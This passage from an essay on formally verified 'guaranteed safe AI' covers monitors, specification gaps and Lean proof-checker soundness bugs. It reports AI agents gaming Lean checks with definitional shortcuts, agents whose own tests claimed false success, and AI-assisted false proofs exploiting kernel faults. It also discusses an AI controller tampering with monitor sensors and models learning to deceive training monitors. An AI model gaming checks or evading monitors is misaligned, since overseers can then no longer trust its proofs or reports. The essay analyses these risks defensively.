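- The fail-safe action works, and starts early enough.

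Mitsch and Platzer state that nobody can guarantee safety if the real system may depart from the model without limit. The monitors would detect the departure at the next reading, but by then it might be too late to recover. If the model allows no departure at all, the fail-safe would take over constantly, because real water never flows exactly as commanded. Engineers therefore have to allow some tolerance and keep a larger margin to compensate.

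Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair objection to promises of unconditional safety. Monitoring makes sense with a conditional guarantee because it tests some of the conditions.

### Where the checking stops

Every monitor depends on its own model. The tank's monitors assume that the level sensor is accurate to 0.2 litres. Engineers could add a second sensor and compare the two, but this assumes that the two won't fail together, for instance because ice has blocked both. An ice detector would need another assumption. Dickson's question about the machine on the bench leads to the same regress. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication to tie the proof to the machine, but this assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware it relies on.

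Adding another monitor cannot end the regress. In practice, engineers continue until they reach something they can measure, then add a margin and limit the conditions in which the system may operate. If the worst wet-road test gave 3.6 m/s², they might use 3 m/s² in the model. To exclude ice, they might forbid the car to drive below 3 °C, or below 4 °C if its thermometer can be wrong by a degree. This replaces the assumption "the road is never icy" with "the thermometer is accurate to one degree, and roads above 3 °C are free of ice", which is much easier to test. Each remaining assumption can still fail, and each adds a term to a sum like the one for the water treatment plant.

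Gentzen's consistency proof also replaced a large assumption with a simpler one, induction up to ε₀, that critics could examine. Unlike that assumption, an assumption about tyres can become false as the tyres wear, so engineers have to keep repeating their measurements.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a self-driving car must continually check whether visibility, sensors and roads are still within the limits for which engineers validated it. Current AI world models predict well what will probably happen next, but they don't usually represent these limits explicitly. A model may learn that crashes are more common in fog without showing how much less safe the car becomes as the fog thickens.

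This counts against using a learned predictor in place of a model that experts have audited. Dickson expects AI to become useful for writing such models only when it is already too dangerous. AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle the question, because finding a proof differs from finding out how slippery a road can be.

The usual engineering methods work well against weather and wear, but a capable AI used as the advanced controller could look for gaps in them. It might drive at the permitted limit exactly where there is oil on the road, or interfere with the sensors that the monitor uses. The margin therefore has to hold in the worst conditions the AI can reach, not only in tests of typical stops, and the monitor and backup have to be out of the AI's control.

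Engineers would identify hazards such as oil and ice through threat modelling, so Hatfield-Dodds's alternative is partly a step in building the model. They can then formalise the result to work out exactly when to brake and what to monitor. If they cannot express a threat in measurable quantities, as with manipulation, a formal model adds little and his advice seems right.

### What would settle the dispute

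People on the two sides have bet on one small test. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds predicted in a comment that nobody would try or that the attempt would fail, and offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of ten to one. One of Dalrymple's co-authors accepted, staking $1,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three physical copies by the end of 2026. The co-author wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock by the end of 2027 and failed.

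The lock is a good test because it is simple and physical, and lock-pickers will look for whatever the model leaves out, such as an unforeseen tool. But Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody builds the lock, which would be little evidence about whether it can be built. Building it successfully would not show that anyone can model a human body.

ARIA originally planned a broader test, to show by the end of its programme that AI tools or controllers with a gatekeeper could improve both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, so evidence from a physical system will probably take longer.

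Operating records would be more informative than a single demonstration. For systems with monitors, they could show how often real behaviour differed from the model, how often the backup then recovered in time, and how often harm occurred even though every check had passed. Many alarms followed by successful recoveries would support Ammann's view. Harm without an alarm would show that the model or the specification had left something out, as the sceptics expect. To find out whether threat modelling would be a better use of the effort, someone would also have to compare these systems with similar ones whose developers had put the same effort into threat modelling instead.

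Records from ordinary use would still not show how well the monitors perform against a capable AI that is trying to get past them. Testing this would require skilled attackers, including AI systems, to control the advanced controller and try to cause harm without setting off an alarm. DARPA's hackers similarly attacked the helicopter from inside its own Linux system.

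## Whether a specification can say what people mean

Even with a perfect model of the world, a proof would still depend on the specification. As the sorting example showed, nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want from a program, because what they want is not a formal object.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also mean dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A programmer could specify either reading exactly and write a program that provably meets the specification, but only the person who made the request can tell which reading is right.

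Let I be the set of input–output pairs that the user intends, and S the set that the specification allows. If S includes pairs outside I, the specification is too weak, and a faulty program can meet it. If S leaves out pairs in I, the specification is too strong, and a good program can fail it. A solver can often work out whether two specifications allow the same pairs, but it cannot compare S with I because only the user knows I (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*).

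### A wrong constant in libcrux

Libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. It includes ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 into d bits each and later expands them again. To expand y, one multiplies it by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers do this by adding half the divisor, dividing and dropping the remainder:

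(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d.

According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, the formal specification of decompression in libcrux added 1664 for rounding instead of 2^(d−1). Adding 1664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3329, but decompression divides by 2^d. For d = 4 and y = 1, the exact value is about 208.06, so the standard gives 208, but the specification gives 312.

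The program used the right formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the specification's mistake. But the build system accepted the proof without checking it, although the project's documentation listed this part as verified. Symbolic Software also found that the specification of encryption left out a step that the program performed correctly.

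Symbolic Software sells security services and was already in a public dispute with Cryspen. It also overstates the finding by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input. For d = 11, they agree on more than two-thirds of inputs, including 0 and 1, so a tester who tried only those two inputs at that setting would have missed the error.

Before the finding, Bhargavan (2026) wrote for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Bhargavan acknowledges that specifications can be wrong. In nine years, the developers of HACL*, an older library that libcrux draws on, twice found errors in their specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. Bhargavan adds that libcrux is only partly verified, and its maintainers describe it as a pre-release and ask people to contact them before using it in production.

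*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, Symbolic Software, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, as earlier studies of verified software would suggest, but four were in specifications or proofs.

A proof that someone checks tests the specification to some extent, because a mistake in the specification but not in the program makes the proof fail. This protection is weaker if one AI model writes both the specification and the program, since the same misunderstanding can end up in each.

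### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For each problem, the agents had to specify the valid inputs and correct outputs in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. The researchers turned each specification into a program that could check individual cases, then ran it on the official contest tests and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions. A specification passed only if its program classified every case correctly.

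The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed the tests for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones. The models often failed to specify problems they could solve. Newer models probably do better, but the scores kept falling as the researchers added test cases, so even the best score may have been too high.

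In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what verification misses. They had five models produce 13,716 files for 762 tasks, with a program, a specification and a proof in each file. For the files that Verus accepted, they checked whether the specification was trivial, whether it judged sample cases correctly, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. In one task, the program had to return a shortest list from a collection. The specification required the right length but not that the list come from the collection, so a program given [1, 2] and [3] could return [9] and still meet it.

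The other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong, because Verus can fail to prove two specifications equivalent even when they are. The sample cases alone rejected 23.6%. Wang and colleagues also flagged 61 references as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. After the researchers repaired one reference, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

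In the earlier example of a water treatment plant, the chance of a gap in the specification was 0.2%. Even the best model in the Codeforces study failed about a hundred times as often, on tasks much simpler than defining every kind of poisonous release. The comparison is a little unfair, since experts would review a water plant's specification many times, but it suggests that the specification could easily be the largest term in the sum.

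### Properties that people can state fully

Contest problems at least have exact specifications. So do several properties that matter for security:

| Property | A full statement of it |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads and writes only within its own memory |
| Access limits | Every file that the program opens is on a given list |
| Information flow | Two runs that differ only in a secret produce the same visible output |
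| Numerical bounds | If no input exceeds 8,191 in absolute value, no output exceeds 23,594 |

The last row comes from a routine in mlkem-native, another implementation of ML-KEM. All four statements refer only to things that engineers have already defined exactly, such as addresses, files and numbers.

Even so, an exact statement can cover less than people meant. The mlkem-native developers want to keep secrets from leaking through how long operations take. For their assembly code, they prove that the sequence of branches, memory accesses and other variable-time instructions depends only on public data. But secrets can still leak through effects that the statement does not cover, such as the processor running instructions before determining whether they are needed.

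"The AI does no harm" and "the AI does not manipulate anyone" have no formal statement. First, people have not agreed on how to define harm or manipulation in terms of anything measurable. They disagree, for example, about whether a true but one-sided argument is manipulation, and the answer may depend on what the listener already knows. Second, a full statement would have to describe everything the AI could affect, including people's bodies and beliefs.

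Some requirements are easy to state precisely even though they concern the physical world rather than software. "The car stops before it reaches the obstacle" is one, because distance has an agreed definition and the model of the car includes it. Engineers can sometimes replace a vague requirement like "no harm" with measurable limits, such as a maximum dose for each drug. But a system that searches hard for a high score can stay within every limit and still cause the harm the limits were meant to prevent.

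### Flaws that nobody knows about

A property can also be clearly defined and still be impossible to specify. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter who strongly favours proof-carrying code asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some old database server on the internet. Each message the program sends might be normal and permitted, but a particular sequence of them could crash the server.

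The commenter contrasted proving that a program is no threat to anything else with proving that it is secure against attack. A security proof is about the program's own behavior on any input, which people already know how to specify. To prove that the program threatens nothing else, one would first have to describe everything else, including flaws that no one has discovered.

Making the specification more cautious does not help. For any message, someone could build a machine that fails when it receives that message. A program that is safe for every possible machine must therefore send nothing. Limiting the specification to machines that exist requires knowing their code. The commenter expected it to be much harder to solve the equivalent problem in biology, which is proving that a piece of DNA poses no indirect threat to people.

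This objection seems right about the property as stated, but engineers can often move the requirement to the receiving machine. "No message can crash this server" is a property of one server, and its owner can try to prove it. A proof about lean-zip's unverified parser could have ruled out the crash that a 156-byte file caused, without anyone listing dangerous files in advance. The sender then only needs a specification that limits it to contacting verified machines. This is another reason to verify the software around an AI, but it doesn't protect the many unverified machines, or human bodies, which nobody can rebuild to a specification.

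### Ammann's replies

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Tom Dietterich, who argued that proving safety in an open world would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. Other critics doubted that a formal specification could ever capture what people mean by safety.

Ammann first replies that a safety specification does not have to include everything people value. It can list the states that the system must not enter in a particular setting, while a separate specification describes the task. The verifier then checks that the system reaches its goal and avoids the forbidden states on the way.

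This works well for a power grid, where engineers already know which voltages and loads are dangerous. It works less well where dangerous states are hard to define, and Ammann concedes that the approach is poorly suited to problems that depend on how particular individuals act. It also doesn't solve the problem of unknown flaws. "The server has crashed" is easy to forbid, but the verifier can't determine which messages lead to that state without a model of the server.

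Ammann also extends the earlier argument for explicit assumptions to specifications, which different people can inspect. By contrast, when developers train a model on a written constitution, it is unclear how the text affects the model's behaviour. Being able to inspect a specification is an advantage, but only for people who can read it or have tools that explain it. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to find gaps in specifications by generating surprising consequences and counterexamples.

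### Testing a specification

One way to find such counterexamples is to change correct outputs and check whether the specification rejects the changed versions. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". Automated testing showed that it was too weak, because an empty result always meets it. The specification should also have required every element that is in both lists to be in the result.

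Testers can also add bugs to a correct program and check whether the specification rejects the broken versions. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), only 39.5% of the specifications that GPT-5 wrote both accepted the correct program and rejected every broken one. These tests find only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to introduce, and they rely on someone already knowing the correct output.

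Users who cannot read formulas can still judge examples. The tool TiCoder finds inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs, and the user picks the right one. Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, they judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) have an AI translate each formal statement back into English and compare it with the original, clause by clause. If two good candidates remain, the user sees a case on which they differ, such as inserting an empty value into a list. With a small model, this method raised the share of correct answers on one set of tasks from 75% to 91.6%. But the test replaced the user with a program that had access to the right answer, and real users can misjudge an example.

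Further checks help less if they miss the same errors. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. If 22% of specifications are wrong, and a judge with that miss rate never rejects a good one, about 7% of the specifications it passes will still be wrong. A second judge with the same miss rate would reduce this to about 2%, but only if its misses were independent of the first judge's.

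AI models often make the same mistakes. Dai and colleagues asked one to specify a program that finds the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is no such position. Of its 30 attempts, eight wrongly allowed −1 even when such a position exists and only five were right, so taking a vote would have selected the wrong specification.

Their remedy is to have the model write the specification in two artificial languages whose building blocks differ so much that it cannot copy the structure of one version into the other. The method accepts the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. In tests with small models on two sets of programming tasks, between 44% and 69% of the accepted specifications passed every test, usually a higher share than with voting. The method accepted a specification for only 30% of the tasks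 in one set and 9% in the other. Many errors still got through, partly because the building blocks for both languages came from the same early attempts.

Disagreement between the two versions can be more useful than agreement, because it can reveal a gap in the task description. One task asked whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word, but did not cover the case where the word to look for is empty. All ten versions in one language answered yes for that case, and eight out of ten in the other answered no. More attempts could not have settled the question, because someone had to decide what the answer should be.

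People affected by a specification may want different things. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI would let the public deliberate and decide how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann argues that an explicit specification makes this easier than training methods that developers keep secret. For the water plant, the public might decide what probability of a harmful release is acceptable and whose health should determine the limit. Parents could point out that infants tolerate less nitrate than adults, a fact engineers might have overlooked.

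Deliberation can correct a specification that reflects only its authors' priorities. But it produces an agreement in ordinary language, such as "the water must be safe for infants". Someone still has to turn that agreement into concentrations and time limits, and the people who agreed to the wording can check the result only with examples, restatements and their own judgement, any of which may be wrong.

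## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

Once people have settled on a specification, a proof checker checks whether a given proof of it is valid. The checker can be wrong for two reasons. Its logic may be inconsistent, in which case every statement can be proved in it. Or the logic may be consistent, but a bug in the program that implements it may cause the checker to accept invalid proofs.

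A proof checker can fail because its logic is inconsistent or because its program is incorrect, and trying to rule out either leads to a regress. A proof that the logic is consistent needs another logic, which might also be inconsistent. A proof that the program is correct needs another program to check the proof, and both programs depend on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem restricts only proofs of consistency. A weak theory may therefore be able to prove that the program never accepts a file that breaks the rules, even if the rules themselves lead to a contradiction.

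### The axioms behind the checker

Lean's logic sorts mathematical objects into an endless series of universes. The type of natural numbers belongs to the lowest universe, which is itself an object in the next, and so on. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) reports his earlier result that Lean is consistent if ZFC (ZF set theory with the axiom of choice) with inaccessible cardinals is consistent. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller sizes, either by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets.

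The proof interprets each of Lean's universes as the collection of all sets built up before some inaccessible cardinal. Any Lean proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many universes. If Lean proved a contradiction using n of them, ZFC with enough inaccessible cardinals would prove one too. Lean's consistency therefore rests on the assumption that, for every n, ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. This is stronger than assuming that ZF is consistent, although the existence of an inaccessible cardinal is among the weakest large cardinal axioms.

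This result covered Lean 3. The old proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4, whose kernel has extra features, including nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its elements, and it is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. Carneiro also found an error in a technical lemma, which turned several theorems about Lean's typing rules back into conjectures. The consistency result doesn't depend on these theorems, but a full proof that Lean's checker works correctly would need them.

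In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant with a weaker logic, to prove that its own logic is consistent once the axiom that an infinite set exists is removed. The full logic can prove this because it can construct a universe of finite sets in which the smaller logic is true. To prove the full logic consistent, Harrison had to add an axiom that provides a much larger universe. His proofs covered a detailed model of the program's core, but not the rules for making new definitions.

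MetaRocq is a checker for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), written and largely verified in Rocq. Its correctness proof assumes normalization, which means that every well-formed expression reaches a simplest form after finitely many steps. In Rocq, proofs are expressions too. Under normalization, a proof of False, the statement that is never true, would reduce to a simplest form, but the rules allow no proof of False in that form. Normalization therefore implies that Rocq is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove normalization unless Rocq is inconsistent. The correctness proof also assumes that one component correctly detects recursive definitions that never end, and Carneiro notes that this kind of component has caused soundness bugs.

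Lean's theory lacks normalization, the guarantee that simplifying an expression eventually ends. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed an expression that can be simplified forever. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls. It may then fail to approve a valid proof, but it doesn't approve an invalid one. The limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

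The proofs for most verified software need much weaker assumptions than the existence of inaccessible cardinals. The sorting proof uses only modest arithmetic, so its conclusion would still be true if someone found a contradiction among Lean's higher universes. But passing Lean's check would no longer be evidence for that conclusion, because every statement would then be provable in Lean. Anyone worried about this could repeat the proof in a weaker theory.

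People must also fix the theory before choosing the statement to prove, because otherwise an AI could prove any statement by adding it as an axiom. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) calls a statement "assured" only if it has a proof in a consistent theory fixed in this way.

### From the rules to the machine

Designers usually guard against programming errors by keeping the code that must be correct small. Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF, a theorem prover from the 1970s, treated "theorem" as a type of data that only a few functions, called the kernel, could create. Each function carried out one rule of inference. Programs that searched for proofs had to call the kernel to produce a theorem, so a mistake in those programs could not create a false one.

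HOL Light uses this design, with a kernel of roughly 500 lines. *MYSTIC Challenge* (2024) describes the kernel as arguably the smallest of any proof assistant and small enough to check by hand. The same post compares Isabelle, a proof assistant designed to support many logics, to Hilbert's program, with Isabelle's basic framework playing the role of finitary reasoning.

Lean and Rocq also store each finished proof as data, so that a separately written program can check it again. Chris Bailey wrote one such checker, nanoda, in Rust. Another, Lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. It checked Mathlib and its dependencies in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for the official kernel.

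Since Lean can express proofs about Lean programs, Carneiro has also begun to verify lean4lean. One lemma could not be proved because of a bug. Each expression stored a 20-bit number describing its variables, which overflowed when expressions were very deeply nested. The program then printed an error and continued with the value zero, which enabled unsafe shortcuts. The official kernel had the same bug, and Carneiro could use it to derive a contradiction. Testing would probably not have found the bug, because nobody writes expressions nested that deeply.

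Carneiro has proved the main checking functions correct, assuming the conjectures about typing hold. The handling of inductive types and the step that adds new definitions are still unverified. Even a complete proof would have a weakness, since a faulty Lean checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness. This is unlikely to happen by accident, and rechecking the proof in a different system makes it even less likely.

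Candle is a version of HOL Light verified down to its machine code. Its developers used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem the running program produces follows from the rules of HOL Light's logic. They used CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, so neither the kernel's source code nor its compiler has to be trusted separately. The result still depends on a model of the processor, a universe of sets large enough to interpret the logic, and HOL4. In an exchange with Paulson about independent checking for Isabelle, the developer Makarius wanted a separately written checker, perhaps in CakeML.

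A verified compiler also helps with a problem that Ken Thompson described in 1984. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler in two ways. When it compiles the login program, it makes that program accept a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into the new version. The attacker compiles the altered compiler once and then deletes the changes from its source code. People can now read the source code of the compiler and the login program without finding anything wrong, but every later compiler built with this one will keep inserting the password. The same attack could make a proof checker accept a particular false theorem, however carefully people had read the source code of its kernel.

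CakeML's developers avoid relying on an ordinary compiler by running their own inside the theorem prover HOL4, where each step of the translation is a logical inference. This produces machine code and a theorem that the code matches the source. Thompson's argument still applies to HOL4, which was itself compiled in the ordinary way, but an attacker would have to corrupt the prover so that it fakes this particular proof.

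Another defence uses two unrelated compilers. Each compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the two resulting programs then compile the same source again. If compilation always produces the same output from the same input, the two final programs should be identical. A difference is a sign of tampering or a bug. If they match, a backdoor could remain only if both starting compilers carried it.

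### The faults of 2026

According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone able to do that already had simpler ways to cheat. Lean users can write programs that change how Lean reads a file, so a hostile file could make the word "theorem" mean something else. Rute (2025) had warned on Lean's forum that the community had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial proofs.

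Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs is called comparator. It processes the untrusted file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data that cannot run code. It then compares the exported statement with a trusted copy and has the kernel check the proof. Hulin's fault did not affect comparator.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that relied on another fault in a proof checker. The conjecture states that any positive whole number will reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even and otherwise multiplied by three and increased by one. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a proof checker used by the company he was launching, so he had an interest in showing that other checkers could fail.

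The false proof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained why in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain nested inductive types. Nanoda checked that part, but had an unrelated bug in handling another kind of expression. The proof placed an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel did not check.

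Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the problem. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the fault in nanoda, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists the Lean fault as a medium-severity security vulnerability.

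Lean's notes for August 2026 list five soundness bugs that the new version fixed, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator if it used only the official kernel. The September notes describe three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three, using the company's internal models.

| Fault in Lean | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|
| Part of a nested inductive type went unchecked (July) | Lean4lean had the same fault; nanoda rejected the proof unless it was an old version |
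| The kernel's answer could depend on which questions it had answered before (September) | Nanoda rejected both exploits |
| The kernel skipped a check when it could not tell what kind of expression it had (September) | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably doesn't have the fault |
| A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed (September) | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

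The same release also requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in older versions could make Lean's results unsound. The trusted base therefore includes code that Lean's developers did not write.

The flaw behind Trail of Bits' bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was outside Lean's kernel. For one extreme input, a function that cuts up text gave one result by its logical definition and another when run as compiled code. The proof used an option that lets compiled code settle a calculation, so Lean could derive both results and hence a contradiction. But Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and the list for this proof included an extra one that meant trusting the compiler. A reader who accepted only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

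### Protection against accidents and against attackers

A second checker protects very well against accidental errors. If two checkers each miss one accidental error in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error only once in a million.

An attacker can look for the rare files that all the checkers get wrong, so security depends less on how often each checker fails than on whether each has a fault the attacker can find, and whether a single file can exploit all of those faults. If each checker has a 50% chance of containing such a fault, there is a 25% chance that two independent checkers both do, and about a 3% chance that five all do. Each additional checker in this example only halves the risk.

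Even if two checkers both have faults, a file that exploits one will normally fail in the other, because the other can still detect the bad step. The Collatz proof passed both because the official kernel ignored part of the file, and that part could therefore contain an expression chosen to exploit the fault in nanoda. Lean's notice of 28 July 2026 warns that this kind of kernel fault makes such combinations possible, and tells anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both checkers.

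Checkers are also less independent of one another than they may seem. Lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, so verifying it also provides evidence about the official kernel. But it copied the kernel's handling of inductive types, including the fault. A user who ran all three checkers in mid-July could therefore have seen them all accept the Collatz proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes an experimental checker that correctly rejected all 49 of the arena's bad proofs. That checker began as a copy of nanoda, so it may share faults with nanoda that the 49 tests do not cover.

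Kang and Kim prove that when a model proposes proofs and a checker keeps whatever passes, every proof the checker accepts is correct, provided that the checker computes the relation it is meant to compute. If the checker has a fault, it keeps files that exploit the fault along with valid proofs, and no number of passed tests can show that it has no faults.

Models already take shortcuts when a checker allows them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. Lean's kernel was working correctly, since it checks only whether a proof matches the formal statement.

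Writing a checker with AI does not avoid the problem. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of automated solvers. Four of six independent reviews found faults in the formal meaning the agents had given to the solvers' input language, although the agents' own tests reported full success every time. One reviewer got a false result through the whole system because two programs read the same specially made name differently. The part that reads a file is easy to overlook, but an error there can lead a checker to verify the wrong statement even if the rest of the checker is correct.

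*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max, who works in security and formal methods, and Thomas, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator but is wrong, and experts who discuss it take at least 48 hours to find out.

Max and Thomas both expect more faults and more cheating. Max argues that AI companies will train models on Lean because it checks proofs automatically, and that this kind of training keeps producing models that cheat. A model that learns to deceive both the kernel and the systems monitoring its training could probably deceive many people too. Thomas replies that exploits are brittle and that Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. For example, the faulty definition from the Collatz proof produces an error before it reaches the kernel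 if it is written as ordinary source code. Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in a huge file.

Thomas's argument seems convincing for a proof that experts have a reason to examine, such as a surprising result about a famous conjecture. It is weaker for routine verification. If agents submit thousands of proofs a day that ordinary programs are safe, nobody will spend two days examining each one, so an attacker would choose a routine statement to avoid scrutiny.

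### How much belongs in the kernel

In his postmortem, de Moura attributes the Collatz fault to Lean's implementation and finds no flaw in its underlying theory. He thinks checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two different faults in two programs. Lean's developers therefore plan to add more checkers, testing and internal checks.

In the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson, one of Isabelle's original developers, explains that proof assistants such as HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL do not need inductive types or recursive functions in the kernel. Ordinary code outside the kernel constructs them from simpler notions and proves that they have the right properties. A mistake in that code makes the construction fail but does not produce a false theorem. Paulson doesn't claim that this design rules out soundness bugs. Isabelle has had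 them too, and he says that someone might find a terrible new one tomorrow.

Lean's history gives some reason to take Paulson's question seriously. Lean 3 also built nested inductive types from simpler ones outside the kernel, and Carneiro knows of no reported soundness bug in its kernel. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed, and the Collatz fault was in that code. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nobody searched Lean 3 for bugs with the AI models of 2026.

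A larger kernel can calculate with large numbers directly, where a minimal kernel might need a long chain of inferences, so proofs that rely on such calculations are shorter and quicker to check with the larger kernel. Mathlib also depends on the current design, so changing that design completely would take a lot of work.

The two approaches can be combined. Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models takes steps towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler ones after the kernel has accepted them, so that a verified kernel for a simpler theory could check the translation. It caught both exploits of the fault that made the kernel's results depend on earlier queries. This seems the most promising direction, since users keep the convenient language while the final check depends on a smaller program.

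### Ending the regress in practice

Any proof that the checker's logic is consistent or its program is correct relies on another logic or program, so further proofs can't end the regress. For the logic, people stop at axioms that have been used for a long time without anyone finding a contradiction, and that many other results also depend on. For the program, they stop when a false proof could be accepted only if faults occurred in several unrelated places at once. Both are grounds for trust but not proof, and the grounds for trusting the program are weaker against an opponent that can search all those places for faults.

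Anyone receiving a proof from an untrusted AI can still make the search much harder:

- Fix the statement and the permitted axioms before seeing the proof.
- Accept the proof only as plain data, exported from a sandbox.
- Check it with current versions of several checkers that different people wrote in different languages, at least one of which does not use Lean's runtime.
- Run them on different types of computer, so that one faulty chip or corrupted compiler cannot affect every result.
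- Keep the file and check it again whenever someone repairs a fault.

A large advantage of stored proofs is that they can be rechecked. After the Collatz fault, mathematicians could quickly find out whether Mathlib relied on it, because a corrected kernel can check the whole library in under an hour. A developer can recheck a program's proof in the same way before releasing the program.

Rechecking a proof cannot undo an action already taken on the basis of it. Under the plans for provably safe AI, a DNA synthesiser or a power grid controller would act as soon as its checker approved the proof. For actions like these, it would be sensible to use a much simpler logic and a checker verified down to machine code, and to wait between approval and action so that others can examine the proof.

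The calculation for the water treatment plant included 0.1% for faults in the proof checker and the hardware together. The checker's share is probably much smaller when people or well-behaved programs write the proofs, because the checker would accept an accidental error only if it happened to match a rare fault. But if a capable AI writes the proofs and benefits from getting a false one accepted, 0.1% looks optimistic for any single checker, given the faults of 2026.

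## Whether a system can certify its successor

Rechecking a stored proof works only while the program it describes stays the same. An AI that rewrites itself or builds its successor needs a new proof for each version. If the AI uses its own logic to decide which versions to accept, it faces an obstacle closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is useful. The program starts with some ordinary method for its task and a proof searcher. The searcher systematically tries possible proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that scores the results. Once the searcher proves that switching to some new code would score better than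 continuing to search, the program switches.

Because the proof has to make that comparison, the machine never accepts a small gain when it would do better to wait for a larger one. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) concludes that if no rewrite is provably useful, people won't find one either. This seems right only for people who limit themselves to the same axioms. An engineer may have good evidence from tests that a change helps, but the machine could not act on that evidence without a proof.

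Recent systems named after the Gödel machine do not use proofs to justify their changes. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a language model, judge their changes by benchmarks or statistical estimates.

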